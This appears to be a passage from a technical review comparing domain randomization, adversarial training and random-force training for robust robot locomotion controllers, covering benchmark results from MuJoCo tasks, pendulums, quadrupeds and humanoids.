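*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that the gain from randomization also varies across learners and tasks. The study trained controllers with no randomization and with four increasingly wide ranges, then tested them under changed dynamics. Randomization greatly improved SAC on two walking tasks, and a narrow range worked well for all three learners on a task of spinning an object with a finger. Wider ranges lowered the scores of several combinations of learner and task,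 and no learner benefited consistently more than the others. A comparison of randomization with adversarial training therefore has to use the same learner for both, since no fixed correction can account for a difference in learners.

### The 2024 suite, with one learner for every method

Zouitine and colleagues did that in RRLS, where every method runs on TD3. The parameter ranges are those of the 2022 tasks with three uncertain parameters. For a method with return v, the rescaled score is

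$$\text{score} = \frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\left|\,v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\,\right|}$$

On Walker, for example, the worst-case returns were 1,318 for randomization, 114 for plain TD3 and 2,214 for M2TD3, so randomization scores (1,318 − 114)/(2,214 − 114), or 0.57. The table gives the worst-case returns, with the rescaled scores in the last two columns.

| Robot | Plain TD3 | M2TD3 | DR | RARL | DR score | RARL score |
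|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 2,323 | 20 | 960 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,032 | 2,211 | −212 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Hopper | 69 | 274 | 245 | 170 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 | 71,901 | 64,887 | 67,822 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Walker | 114 | 2,214 | 1,318 | 360 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Average score | | | | | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Randomization scores higher than RARL on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, and lower on Ant and HumanoidStandup. In their discussion, Zouitine and colleagues say that RARL beat randomization on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but the rescaled scores and the unscaled returns in their appendix both contradict this.

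Scores vary widely between seeds. On HumanoidStandup, randomization scored 0.04 with a standard deviation of 4.1, and RARL scored 0.44 with a standard deviation of 2.94. The rescaling exaggerates this spread because it divides by M2TD3's improvement over plain TD3, which was only 11 percent on this robot. With ten seeds, RARL's lead of 0.40 there is about a quarter of its standard error, too small to be evidence that RARL is better. Randomization's lead on Hopper is only about 1.3 standard errors. On the other three robots the gap exceeds three standard errors, with randomization ahead on HalfCheetah and Walker and RARL ahead on Ant. Without HumanoidStandup, the average scores would be 0.64 for randomization and 0.30 for RARL.

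The two studies use different error bars. Zouitine and colleagues give the standard deviation over ten seeds, while Tanabe and colleagues give the standard error, which for ten runs is smaller by a factor of about 3.2. This is partly why the 2024 results look noisier.

When trained with TD3, RARL had a better worst case than plain TD3 on all five robots, whereas in 2022 it had been worse on most tasks. An adversary that blends its own commands into the controller's did worse than plain TD3 on all five, averaging −0.58. RARL's better worst case came with the poor average returns already described. On Hopper, RARL returned 276 on average and 170 at its worst setting, while randomization returned 1,688 and 245. RARL's returns varied much less across settings, but they were consistently low.

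The change of learner may not be the only reason RARL did better. In the 2022 study, RARL's adversary chose one parameter value, while the suite's version can change the physics during an episode. The two studies also report different results for M2TD3. On Ant with three uncertain masses, its worst-case return averaged 100 in 2022 and 2,323 in 2024, although Zouitine and colleagues used the 2022 team's published code and the same number of training steps. On Hopper the two figures were close, at 284 and 274. Because results for the same method on the same task can differ by more than 2,000 points between laboratories, a lead of a few hundred points in one study should carry little weight.

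### A third table with borrowed numbers

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) appears to offer another comparison. On 11 tasks with two or three uncertain parameters, randomization has an average worst-case score of 0.70 and RARL has 0.00. For average return, the scores are 1.21 and −1.71, respectively. The scores use the same formula as in RRLS.

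The team took the results for every method except its own from Tanabe and colleagues, so these columns add no new evidence, and randomization still runs on TD3 and RARL on DDPG. Copying also introduced errors. For Hopper and HalfCheetah, the RARL column for average return repeats the worst-case figures. The 2022 study printed Hopper's worst cases in hundreds and its averages in thousands, so a worst case of 334 on Hopper 2 became an average of 3,340. As a result, RARL seems to beat randomization on both Hopper tasks, but its true averages there were 660 and 470, below randomization's 1,890 and 1,500.

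A similar mix-up of units changes plain TD3's score by a factor of ten in five of the 11 worst-case rows, which makes the original averages unreliable. With the units matched, randomization's average score falls from 0.70 to about 0.28 and RARL's from 0.00 to about −1.35. Ant 3 accounts for most of RARL's drop. The order of the two methods on each task does not depend on the TD3 baseline, and randomization still leads on ten of the 11.

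The study's own method, IWOCS, trains an ordinary controller at one simulator setting, searches for the setting where that controller does worst, trains another ordinary controller there, and repeats. At each moment, the finished system uses the controller whose critic gives the lowest estimate of the return. In states that none of the controllers has learned about, it falls back on one trained with domain randomization. No controller trains against an opponent that is learning at the same time, which removes the main source of instability in RARL. With the same total number of training steps as the other methods, IWOCS scored 1.88 on the worst case, or 2.04 with a plain grid search for the bad settings. One drawback is that it takes roughly twice as long to run as plain SAC.

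Part of that success comes from the learner. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson used SAC, and they also tested SAC alone, trained only at the default physics. On Hopper 2, plain SAC had a worst-case return of about 1,400, compared with 468 for TD3 with randomization and 533 for M2TD3. On Ant 2, plain SAC did worse than plain TD3, returning −1,000 against 1,590. Changing the learner can evidently matter more than adding either an adversary or randomization, which makes the details of the mismatched 2022 comparison between randomization and RARL hard to trust.

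The newest benchmark with both methods, by Chen and colleagues, groups perturbations into four levels of severity and reports averages rather than a minimum over a grid. The lead of robust methods over standard ones shrinks from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest. That result pools 14 methods, several of which defend against corrupted observations, so it does not show whether randomization or RARL holds up better as conditions worsen. It does suggest that robust training in general helps least under the harshest conditions, which are the ones a worst-case test is meant to measure.

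### Why randomization can win a test it does not optimize

Tanabe and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that maximizing the worst-case return is harder than maximizing the average. Training has to find the worst setting while the controller keeps changing, and an error in that search pushes the controller's updates in the wrong direction. An adversarial method may therefore end with a worst-case return well below the best achievable, while randomization gets close to the best average. If that average is good enough, randomization can also produce the higher worst-case return.

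Results for the variant SoftM2TD3 support this account. It trains the controller against all five candidates, rather than only the one that looks worst, and gives more weight to those that have looked worst more often. This makes its objective somewhat closer to randomization's and easier to optimize. SoftM2TD3 had a better worst case than randomization on 15 of 19 tasks, compared with 13 for M2TD3.

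The second explanation concerns the size of the uncertainty set. If a controller performs about equally well everywhere in the set, its average and its worst case are nearly the same number, so randomization optimizes the right thing without meaning to. A short argument shows how far this goes. Let θ_A be the controller with the highest average return and θ_M the one with the highest worst-case return. The worst case of θ_M cannot be higher than its own average, and its average cannot be higher than that of θ_A:

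$$\min_{\xi} J(\theta_M,\xi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta_M,\xi)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\theta_A,\xi)\big]$$

So no controller's worst-case return can exceed the average return of θ_A. An adversary can therefore improve on the worst case of θ_A by at most the gap between θ_A's average and worst-case returns. The table applies this bound to five of the 2022 tasks, with the randomized controller as θ_A.

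| Task | DR average | DR worst | Room for improvement | M2TD3 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Hopper 1 | 3,440 | 3,420 | 20 | 2,880 |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 8,110 | 6,760 | 1,350 | 5,270 |
| Hopper 1 | 2,570 | 528 | 2,042 | 621 |
| InvertedPendulum 1 | 932 | 318 | 614 | 822 |
| Ant 2 | 6,320 | 1,640 | 4,680 | 4,130 |

Tanabe and colleagues designed the two "small" tasks to test the effect of range. Small Hopper 1 varies friction from 0.1 to 2.0, and Hopper 1 extends the range to 3.0. On the small range, training against an adversary gained almost nothing. Plain TD3 had a worst-case return of 2,840, nearly as good as M2TD3's, and M2TD3 finished 540 points behind randomization. Extending the range to 3.0 lowered plain TD3 to 400, and both M2TD3 and randomization fell below 650. Almost all of the task's difficulty therefore comes from frictions between 2.0 and 3.0, and a designer who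 set the upper limit at 2.0 would conclude that Hopper hardly needs hardening.

The calculation assumes that randomization found the best average, but sometimes it did not. M2TD3 had a higher average on six of the 19 tasks, including Hopper 1. On Hopper 2, the worst-case return of IWOCS was 3,268, far above the average of 1,890 for randomization. The randomized controller must be well trained for a narrow gap to be good evidence that an adversary has little to offer.

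Zouitine and colleagues offer another explanation for HalfCheetah, the one robot in their suite where randomization matched or slightly beat M2TD3 on the worst case. They argue that the robot is naturally well balanced even when its mass and friction change, so it doesn't need to be trained to be cautious. This is plausible, but the robot still needed training under varied physics, even if it didn't need an adversary to choose the physics. Plain TD3 returned −546 at its worst setting, and randomization raised this to 2,211.

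EPOpt falls between the two objectives because it randomizes the simulator but trains on the worst cases. In *User-Oriented Robust Reinforcement Learning*, You, Yu and colleagues (2022) compared it with ordinary randomization on six tasks, training every method with PPO and using six seeds. They drew 100 test settings from a bell curve over moderate ranges of density and friction, or of body size and length for a reaching arm, and measured the average return over the worst tenth of episodes. This measure is less harsh than the minimum over a grid and depends less on any one unlucky setting.

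EPOpt did better than uniform randomization on five of the six tasks by that measure, but mostly by less than the spread between seeds. On Hopper, for instance, it scored 664 with a standard deviation of 496, against 442 with a standard deviation of 136. MRPO, a later method that combines average and worst-case performance in one objective, had a more convincing lead on HalfCheetah, with 2,523 against 1,895. Neither method trains a second network, so these results are not direct evidence about RARL. EPOpt also had a higher average than uniform randomization on five of the six tasks, even though uniform randomization optimizes the average. A method can score higher on the measure its rival optimizes because its training runs happened to go better, which is common with six to ten seeds.

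## Fixed pushes, and whether the force must be learned

Most of the tests described so far changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction. A test with fixed pushes should suit RARL better, because its original adversary also applied forces. But if RARL beats domain randomization on such a test, the reason could be that it trains with forces rather than varied parameters, or that its adversary learns the disturbances rather than drawing them without regard to the controller's weaknesses.

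| What varies | Drawn at random | Chosen by an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator parameters | Domain randomization | M2TD3; RARL as Tanabe and colleagues implemented it |
| Forces on the robot | Random-force training | RARL as Pinto and colleagues introduced it |

The 2017 RARL differs from domain randomization in two ways, because it applies pushes instead of varying simulator parameters and learns them instead of sampling them at random. If RARL wins a comparison, the reason might be only that practice under pushes helps, in which case the pushes could be random and the second network would be unnecessary. Training with random forces is an easy way to separate the two effects, since it needs no second network and avoids unstable max-min training, yet most comparisons leave it out.

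### Seven methods on two pendulums

Lee and Lee include all the methods needed for this comparison, on two small tasks. One is InvertedPendulum, and the other, InvertedDoublePendulum, hinges a second pole to the top of the first. The program charges a cost at every step, which on the first task is

$$c = \theta^2 + 0.1\,x^2 + 0.001\,a^2$$

where θ is the pole's angle from vertical in radians, x the cart's position and a the motor command. Episodes on this task always last 100 steps, even if the pole falls. On the double pendulum, an episode ends as soon as the tip drops to a height of one metre, and the controller pays a one-time cost of 10.

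All seven methods use the learning algorithm DDPG, the same network sizes, 100,000 training steps and 20 seeds. Plain DDPG trains without disturbance. Domain randomization multiplies the masses by random factors at the start of each episode. The factors range from 0.25 to 8 for the single pole, and from 0.5 to 2 for its cart and for both poles of the double pendulum. RARL's adversary pushes the single pole sideways with a force of at most 2.5, and pushes the upper pole of the double pendulum with a force of at most 5. Two other adversaries act through the motor. One replaces the controller's command 10% of the time, and the other blends its command into the controller's with a weight of 0.1. Random-force training pushes the same pole as RARL, but draws each force from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

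The seventh method, CoDRA, is Lee and Lee's own. RARL's adversary gains from any extra force that does extra damage, so it tends to push as hard as the cap allows. CoDRA instead makes the adversary maximize the ratio of the accumulated cost to the accumulated squared force w:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k w_k^2\big]}$$

The discount γ is 0.99, so each step counts 1 percent less than the one before. The adversary learns from the gradient of log J, which is the relative rise in cost minus the relative rise in squared force. Pushing 10 percent harder raises the squared force by 21 percent, so it helps the adversary only if the cost rises by more than that. Near the upright position, a pendulum is almost a linear system, in which scaling every push by the same factor leaves the ratio of cost to squared force unchanged. The adversary can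 therefore gain there by improving the timing and direction of its pushes, but not by changing their size.

The controller still learns to lower its cost, as in RARL, and only the disturbances differ. The ratio resembles the one in H-infinity control, a branch of control theory that bounds how much any disturbance can affect a system. Lee and Lee point out that CoDRA does not guarantee such a bound.

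In the test, they remove all the adversaries and apply a constant sideways push for the whole episode, at seven strengths from 0 to 6. The strongest push exceeds either adversary's cap. In a separate test without pushes, they try 15 combinations of masses on the single pendulum and nine on the double.

### The single pendulum

The table gives mean discounted costs on InvertedPendulum, where lower is better.

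| Method | No push | Push of 6 | Worst mass setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDPG | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| DR | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Command replacement | 4.24 | 43.33 | 20.28 |
| Command blending | 8.17 | 34.66 | 28.73 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Domain randomization did best in the worst mass setting, with a cost of 11.78 against 21.85 for RARL, but worst under the strongest push, with 53.59 against 28.48. RARL's adversary hardly helped against the push, since plain DDPG, with no hardening, had a cost of 28.76, within 1 percent of RARL's. Domain randomization trailed RARL there because randomizing the masses made the controller worse at resisting pushes.

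RARL also did slightly worse than plain DDPG in the worst mass setting, whereas in the 2017 experiments training against a force adversary had helped controllers cope with changed masses. Lee and Lee used a different learner and trained for only 100,000 steps, so their result does not refute the earlier one, but it shows that the benefit can disappear even on a task as simple as balancing a pole.

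Most of these differences are uncertain. Over the 20 seeds, the standard deviation of the cost under the strongest push is 19 for RARL and 23 for CoDRA. Discounting over 100 steps gives a total weight of about 63, so a cost of 28 corresponds to a pole leaning 38 degrees throughout the episode. The averages therefore probably mix controllers that held the pole with controllers that dropped it. If randomization's results varied as much as RARL's, the gap of 25 between the two methods would be about four standard errors, which is large enough to take seriously. The gap of 0.28 between RARL and plain DDPG is far too small to show a difference.

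Random forces did poorly in every column and had the highest cost in the worst mass setting. Lee and Lee conclude that training under a strong random force does not carry over to changed masses on this task. That fairly describes this control, but its forces did not match the adversary's. With a standard deviation of 3, about 40 percent of the draws exceed 2.5 in magnitude, the limit for RARL and CoDRA. The forces also change direction constantly. If the program redraws them at every control step, 25 times a second, their average over one second has a standard deviation of only 0.6, while the test applies a steady push of up to 6. A control that drew one sideways force per episode and held it would have been closer to the test.

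### The double pendulum

CoDRA and random forces both did far better on InvertedDoublePendulum. The last column gives the t-statistic, the difference between the two costs divided by its standard error. Negative values favour CoDRA. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance, although Lee and Lee did not correct for making many comparisons.

| Test | CoDRA | Best of the other six | t |
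|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) | −4.1 |
| Push of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) | −5.9 |
| Push of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) | −6.8 |
| Push of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) | −2.1 |
| Mean over all mass settings | 0.89 | 1.28 (random forces) | −1.3 |
| Half-weight lower pole, double-weight upper pole | 6.17 | 1.65 (command replacement) | +4.6 |

CoDRA had the lowest cost at every push. Its controllers never fell at pushes up to 2. At a push of 4, they fell in 8 percent of episodes, compared with 54 to 100 percent for the methods in the main comparison, which leaves out random forces. Nearly all controllers fell at a push of 6, including CoDRA's in 78 percent of episodes.

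Among the other six methods, random-force training had the lowest cost at pushes up to 2 and in eight of the nine mass settings. It beat domain randomization in those eight settings even though it never varied mass, while domain randomization had trained on exactly the range of masses tested. Random forces were therefore better training than RARL's learned forces for small pushes and changed masses, but worse for pushes of 4 and 6. A learned force beat random ones at every push only after Lee and Lee regulated the adversary.

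CoDRA's advantage over random forces is less certain when the masses change. It had the lower cost in the same eight of nine settings, but the difference in mean cost over all nine could be due to chance. With a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, about three quarters of its total over the nine settings. Its average over the other eight was about 0.23. Lee and Lee suggest that the method is least reliable when the weight is at the tip.

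Part of CoDRA's lead may come from better training in general. With no push, plain DDPG's cost was about 30 times CoDRA's, and domain randomization's was about 13 times CoDRA's. Those controllers had not learned to balance the double pendulum well in 100,000 steps, so their costs under pushes partly reflect unfinished training. The same problem affected the 2017 comparison, where ordinary training produced more failed runs. A longer training run would show how much of the gap remains once every method can do the undisturbed task.

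CoDRA differs from RARL in its update schedule as well as its adversary's objective. It updates both networks at every step, while RARL alternates between them in blocks of ten episodes. Tanabe and colleagues had blamed alternating updates for RARL's failures, so some of CoDRA's improvement could come from the new schedule.

### How far the pendulum results reach

With 20 seeds per method, these experiments are better replicated than most in this literature, and they show that a learned force can beat random forces on at least one task. That advantage did not carry over to the single pendulum, where random forces and the regulated adversary both did worse than plain DDPG under the strongest push. Lee and Lee attribute the difference between the tasks to how much an unregulated adversary destabilizes training. A push that topples the double pendulum ends the episode, leaving training little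 chance to recover, whereas the single pendulum's episode continues. The tasks also differ in the number of poles, the motor's strength and the adversary's cap, among other things, so this explanation needs a test in which only the ending rule changes.

Neither task includes walking. The system has one motor, and a sideways push has much the same effect whenever it arrives. A walking robot makes and breaks contact with the ground several times a second, so the same push may do nothing while both feet are planted but topple the robot when one foot is in the air. This gives an adversary more to gain from timing its pushes. Lee and Lee list larger robots as future work.

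### Random forces on legged robots

Designers of legged robots used random pushes in training well before they used learned ones. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), an early example, pushed a simulated Minitaur quadruped in a random direction every 1.2 seconds, with a force of 130 to 220 newtons lasting 0.06 seconds. The settings for random pushes can determine how well they perform as a control. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (2023) compared training under forces of up to 50 newtons, training under forces of up to 1,000 newtons from the start, and a curriculum that raised the forces gradually. In tests with forces of up to 1,000 newtons, the curriculum got the robot furthest on every terrain. A study that compares an adversary with large random forces applied from the first episode would therefore overstate the adversary's advantage.

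Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, asked whether random forces could replace parameter randomization on quadrupeds. They started from random force injection, which *Crossing The Gap* (2020) had studied on a robot arm. This method adds a new random force to the simulator's equations of motion at every time step and leaves masses and friction unchanged. They first tried pushing the body of the quadruped ANYmal C. With limits above 5 newtons of force and 3 newton-metres of torque, the robot learned to pronk, or bounce on all four legs at once. That gait resists pushes but wastes energy and is unsuitable for the real robot, so they added random torques at the joints only.

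Campanaro and colleagues tried two kinds of random torque. The first changes at every update of the joint controllers. The second stays fixed for a whole episode, and its effect is easy to calculate. Each joint has a spring-like controller that pulls it toward a target angle q* with stiffness K. If an extra torque τ acts on the joint and nothing else loads it, the joint comes to rest where the two balance:

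$$K(q^* - q) + \tau = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = q^* + \tau/K$$

ANYmal C's controller has a stiffness of 80, so a constant torque of 20 newton-metres shifts a joint by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. A heavy load on the robot's back would also make its joints settle away from their targets. A torque that changes at every step mostly alters how fast a joint reaches its target, which resembles a change in delay or friction. The team's preferred mixture, ERFI-50, applies the changing torque in half of the parallel simulations and the fixed torque in the other half.

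Campanaro and colleagues compared these controllers with one trained under extensive domain randomization and with a neural-network model of the robot's motors. In a second simulator, each controller had eight seconds to walk at least 2.5 metres forward, which required climbing at least one step of a random staircase. Each test setting used 50 staircases. The tests changed one condition at a time, including body mass (22 to 65 kilograms, with 27 in training), friction, and a push of up to 150 newtons lasting three seconds.

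Torques that changed at every step produced the least robust controllers. Torques fixed for an episode, alone or in the ERFI-50 mixture, raised the success rate under changed mass by 53 percent on average compared with the changing torques. Adding both torques together in every simulation raised it by 41 percent. The two better methods came close to the controller trained with domain randomization and sometimes beat it, although the test simulator used a neural-network motor model and only the randomized controller had trained with one. When the team mounted an arm on the robot's back, which no controller had trained with, the gap between the controllers trained with fixed torques and those trained with changing torques widened.

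So a few random torques can give much of the benefit of randomizing a long list of parameters, provided that some of them persist. In the pendulum experiment, the random force changed at every step, while the learned one could keep pushing in the same direction. Part of the learned adversary's advantage there could therefore come from persistence, which a random force could also have. Vinitsky and colleagues' wind example illustrates the same point. However, Campanaro and colleagues did not train an adversary. Their 50 trials per setting also varied the staircase but not the training run, so small differences between their methods may be due to luck in training.

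### Randomly drawn networks on a humanoid

A learned adversary's forces depend on what the robot is doing, and they are also optimized to do damage. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, test disturbances that have the first property without the second. They begin by making the idea behind RARL exact. Write F₀(s, q̈) for the total torque that the simulator's default equations require to give the joints an acceleration q̈ when the robot is in state s. It covers inertia, velocity effects, gravity and ground contact, and with the default parameters it equals the motor torque u. Changing any set of parameters p, such as masses, friction or damping, is then equivalent to keeping the defaults and adding a torque d that depends on the state:

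$$F_0(s,\ddot q) = u + d(s;p)$$

Domain randomization draws the extra torque d from a limited family, because the simulator's formulas fix its form and only the numbers in p change. If the real robot has an effect that the formulas lack, such as springiness in the gears, no randomization range will include it.

Cha and colleagues replace d with the output of a small neural network. They draw the network's weights at random at the start of each episode and never train them. The network takes the robot's state as input and outputs joint torques of up to 50 newton-metres and a force of up to 80 newtons on the body. Half of the 4,096 parallel simulations run without disturbance so that the robot can learn a normal gait.

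The team compared three methods of training controllers for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 centimetres tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. The first baseline, domain randomization, varied friction, masses and motor properties, and included random pushes. The second was the extended random force injection of Campanaro and colleagues. In the main comparison, 2,048 simulated robots walked for 20 seconds at a commanded speed of 0.4 metres per second. The table gives the share that succeeded, first with the parameter ranges used to train the randomized controller and then with wider ones.

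| Training method | Training ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| DR with random pushes | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Extended random force injection | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Randomly drawn networks | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The randomly drawn networks did better than domain randomization even on randomization's own training ranges. Extended random force injection came last, which Cha and colleagues attribute to its training disturbances not matching those in the test. Random force injection did better than domain randomization when the tests used physics that neither had trained on. In a different simulator, with springs added at the joints and a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second, the controllers trained with domain randomization did not move forward. Those trained with random force injection averaged 0.06 metres per second, and those trained with random networks averaged 0.36. On soft, uneven ground,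 all three controllers trained with domain randomization fell within six seconds, while two of the three trained with random force injection fell later, at 12 and 52 seconds. All three trained with random networks stayed up for the full minute.

Results on the real robot were similar. On a laboratory floor, the three methods tracked commands about equally well. When the team fitted heavier feet, added batteries and had the robot walk on a six-centimetre-thick gym mat, it fell with every seed of the randomized controllers. Random force injection worked in some seeds, and random networks worked in all of them.

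The randomized baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be. In the spring test, it averaged only 0.42 metres per second before the springs were in place, against a command of 0.80. Elsewhere Cha and colleagues report a typical tracking error of 0.20 metres per second for the same method, simulator and command, which is inconsistent with an average shortfall of 0.38. The critic network, which estimates returns during training, received the exact disturbance torques as inputs, but its listed inputs do not include friction or mass, so the randomized controllers may have trained with a less informed critic. These points could explain part of the gap, but probably not the failures in every seed on the mat.

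The experiment is good evidence that state-dependent disturbances can help even when they don't target the robot's weaknesses. It is still unclear whether targeting those weaknesses would help more, because Cha and colleagues did not train an adversary under the same limits.

### Random pushes as standard practice

Recent humanoid projects include random pushes by default. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) push simulated Unitree G1 and Booster T1 robots every 5 to 10 seconds in normal training and every 1 to 3 seconds in a harder version. FastSAC and FastTD3, which reuse old experience, learned quickly under the frequent pushes, while PPO struggled. A random-force control trained with PPO could therefore look weak because of the learning algorithm, as RARL did when trained with DDPG.

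Some projects list pushes among their randomized parameters. The randomization table in *X-WBC* (2026) includes sudden changes of up to 0.5 metres per second in the robot's horizontal velocity along each axis. For the 35-kilogram G1, a change of that size is equivalent to a 175-newton push lasting a tenth of a second. *CAP* (2026) applies forces of up to 50 newtons along each axis every eight control steps.

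The term "domain randomization" therefore covers different things in different studies. In the MuJoCo benchmarks it usually means changed masses and friction, so a force adversary has the advantage of being the only method that trains under pushes. In humanoid work it often includes random pushes already, so an adversary that beats it must offer more than practice at being pushed. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* that an adversary can do this, and that basic domain randomization does not guarantee enough resistance to disturbances on quadrupeds. They train a "disturber" alongside the controller.

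## Tests against freshly trained attackers on legged robots

A fixed push tests the controller against a disturbance the experimenter thought of beforehand. A freshly trained attacker learns to topple the frozen controller within a set limit, so it can find disturbances the experimenter may have missed. Only the attacker is learning, so the instability seen in RARL does not arise.

Experimenters can score the test by counting how often the robot falls under a given limit on the attacker, or by lowering that limit step by step to find the smallest one at which the attacker still topples the robot. The smallest limit is more informative when the robot falls every time at full force under both controllers being compared.

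### Four push tests and a learned attacker

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms. The first controller was a small open-source network that controls walking without sensing the terrain. They commanded the robot to walk forward at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. The attacker received the same inputs as the controller and pushed the robot's body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis, choosing a new force every time the controller acted.

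For comparison, Shi and colleagues ran four push tests with the same force range:

- a random force that stays constant
- random forces applied at 0.5 hertz, or one every two seconds
- forces of maximum size in random directions, at the same rate
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the four made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made it fall every time. A push of 100 newtons lasting 0.2 seconds changes the speed of a 50-kilogram body by only 0.4 metres per second, so it is unsurprising that the robot survived single impacts. The learned attacker could combine many such pushes and time each one to the robot's steps.

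This experiment compares only ways of testing a controller, because the controller had trained without random pushes. It still passed four tests of push resistance, so a designer who relied on those tests would have seen no reason to harden it against pushes.

Recent work still tests robots with fixed pushes. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tests a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid with 0.1-second pushes of 50 to 300 newtons from eight directions. The robot recovered from every push of up to 100 newtons. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) report that their quadruped survived 77 percent of a grid of disturbances, against 50 percent for the underlying model-based controller. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) compares biped controllers trained with and without adversarial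 perturbations, but tests them with constant pushes and noisy commands. At the highest noise level, the controller trained without adversarial perturbations succeeded 12 percent of the time. Such scores are useful for comparing controllers under ordinary bumps, but the ANYmal result suggests that a perfect score on a push grid is weak evidence that a robot would withstand a sequence of pushes chosen to exploit its gait.

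### Random pushes raise the limit without closing the gap

To test randomization, Shi and colleagues trained one controller without it and another under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. They then trained an attacker with the same 100-newton limit against the second controller, and the robot still fell.

Shi and colleagues also measured how much force each attacker needed to make the robot fall. Each attacker trained under varying force limits, so its network could attack at any of them. The researchers then tested each attacker against its own controller on different terrains, lowering the limit until the robot stayed up. The controller trained with random pushes withstood larger forces than the one trained without them. A third controller, made by fine-tuning the randomized one against a learned attacker, withstood the largest forces, even though the test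 used a newly trained attacker. The benefit of fine-tuning was especially clear on uneven ground.

Shi and colleagues conclude that randomization alone does not make a controller robust to learned attacks, and that such attacks can complement randomization. The design supports both claims. During fine-tuning, the attacker replaced random disturbances for only some of the simulated robots, so the best controller learned from both. However, Shi and colleagues did not train a controller against an attacker alone, so it is unclear whether the random disturbances were necessary. They also did not give the randomized controller equal extra training under random pushes, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

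They suspect that random draws rarely produce a dangerous sequence of disturbances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fall requires seven pushes in a row, each from a specific quarter of all directions. If the program draws every direction independently, the chance that seven given pushes all meet this requirement is (1/4)⁷, or 1 in 16,384. A simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel will produce such sequences fairly often, but they make up so little of the data that a controller trained for its average return gains almost nothing by preparing for them.

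Random pushes have the advantage of covering all directions from the start. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues restricted the random pushes to within 45 degrees of the robot's forward and backward axis. The first attacker toppled the robot with pushes toward one side. Fine-tuning against that attacker strengthened the controller on that side only, and a second attacker then toppled it toward the other. A second round of fine-tuning was needed to protect both sides. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the same failure in their wind example. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, random pushes from every direction could have prevented it. An adversary is more valuable when the weakness depends on timing or on a combination of disturbances that the designer would not think to include.

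### Why a plain zero-sum attacker failed

Shi and colleagues also trained an attacker with RARL's zero-sum reward against a frozen controller, and it failed to make the robot fall. Their own attacker had a different reward, which at each step is

$$r^{\text{adv}} = -\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + c_1\,g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_3\sum_j \max\!\Big(\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}}-1,\;0\Big)$$

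The first term subtracts one point from the attacker's reward for every step that the robot has not failed. The second rises as the body tips over, the third rewards fast rolling and pitching, and the last rewards torques τ that exceed a joint's limit. The weights c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the balance among these three terms, which help the attacker learn before it has caused its first fall. Shi and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see which mattered.

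| Attacker's reward | Training iterations to converge | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for survival | 280 | No |
| No tilt or shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The hints made learning faster, but the survival penalty was necessary. Shi and colleagues explain that a walking controller's reward covers more than staying upright, including following the commanded speed, lifting the feet and saving torque. An attacker that gets the negative of this reward learns to make the robot walk badly and waste torque. It has no reason to make the robot fall, because a fall ends the episode with a reward of zero, while a robot that keeps stumbling keeps collecting penalties, which count as gains for the attacker.

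Suppose a stumbling robot receives −0.2 per step. With a discount of 0.99, a zero-sum attacker that keeps it stumbling indefinitely collects 0.2/(1 − 0.99), or 20 points, while one that topples it at once gets nothing. If the stumbling robot instead received +0.2 per step, the attacker would lose 20 points by letting it continue and would score higher by toppling it. A zero-sum attacker's success therefore depends on whether bad walking still earns the controller a positive reward. In the standard Hopper task, the robot receives a bonus for every step it stays up, so the attacker gains a lot by toppling it. The reward for a real quadruped can contain many penalties and no such bonus, so a method that works on Hopper may fail on the quadruped even with its code unchanged.

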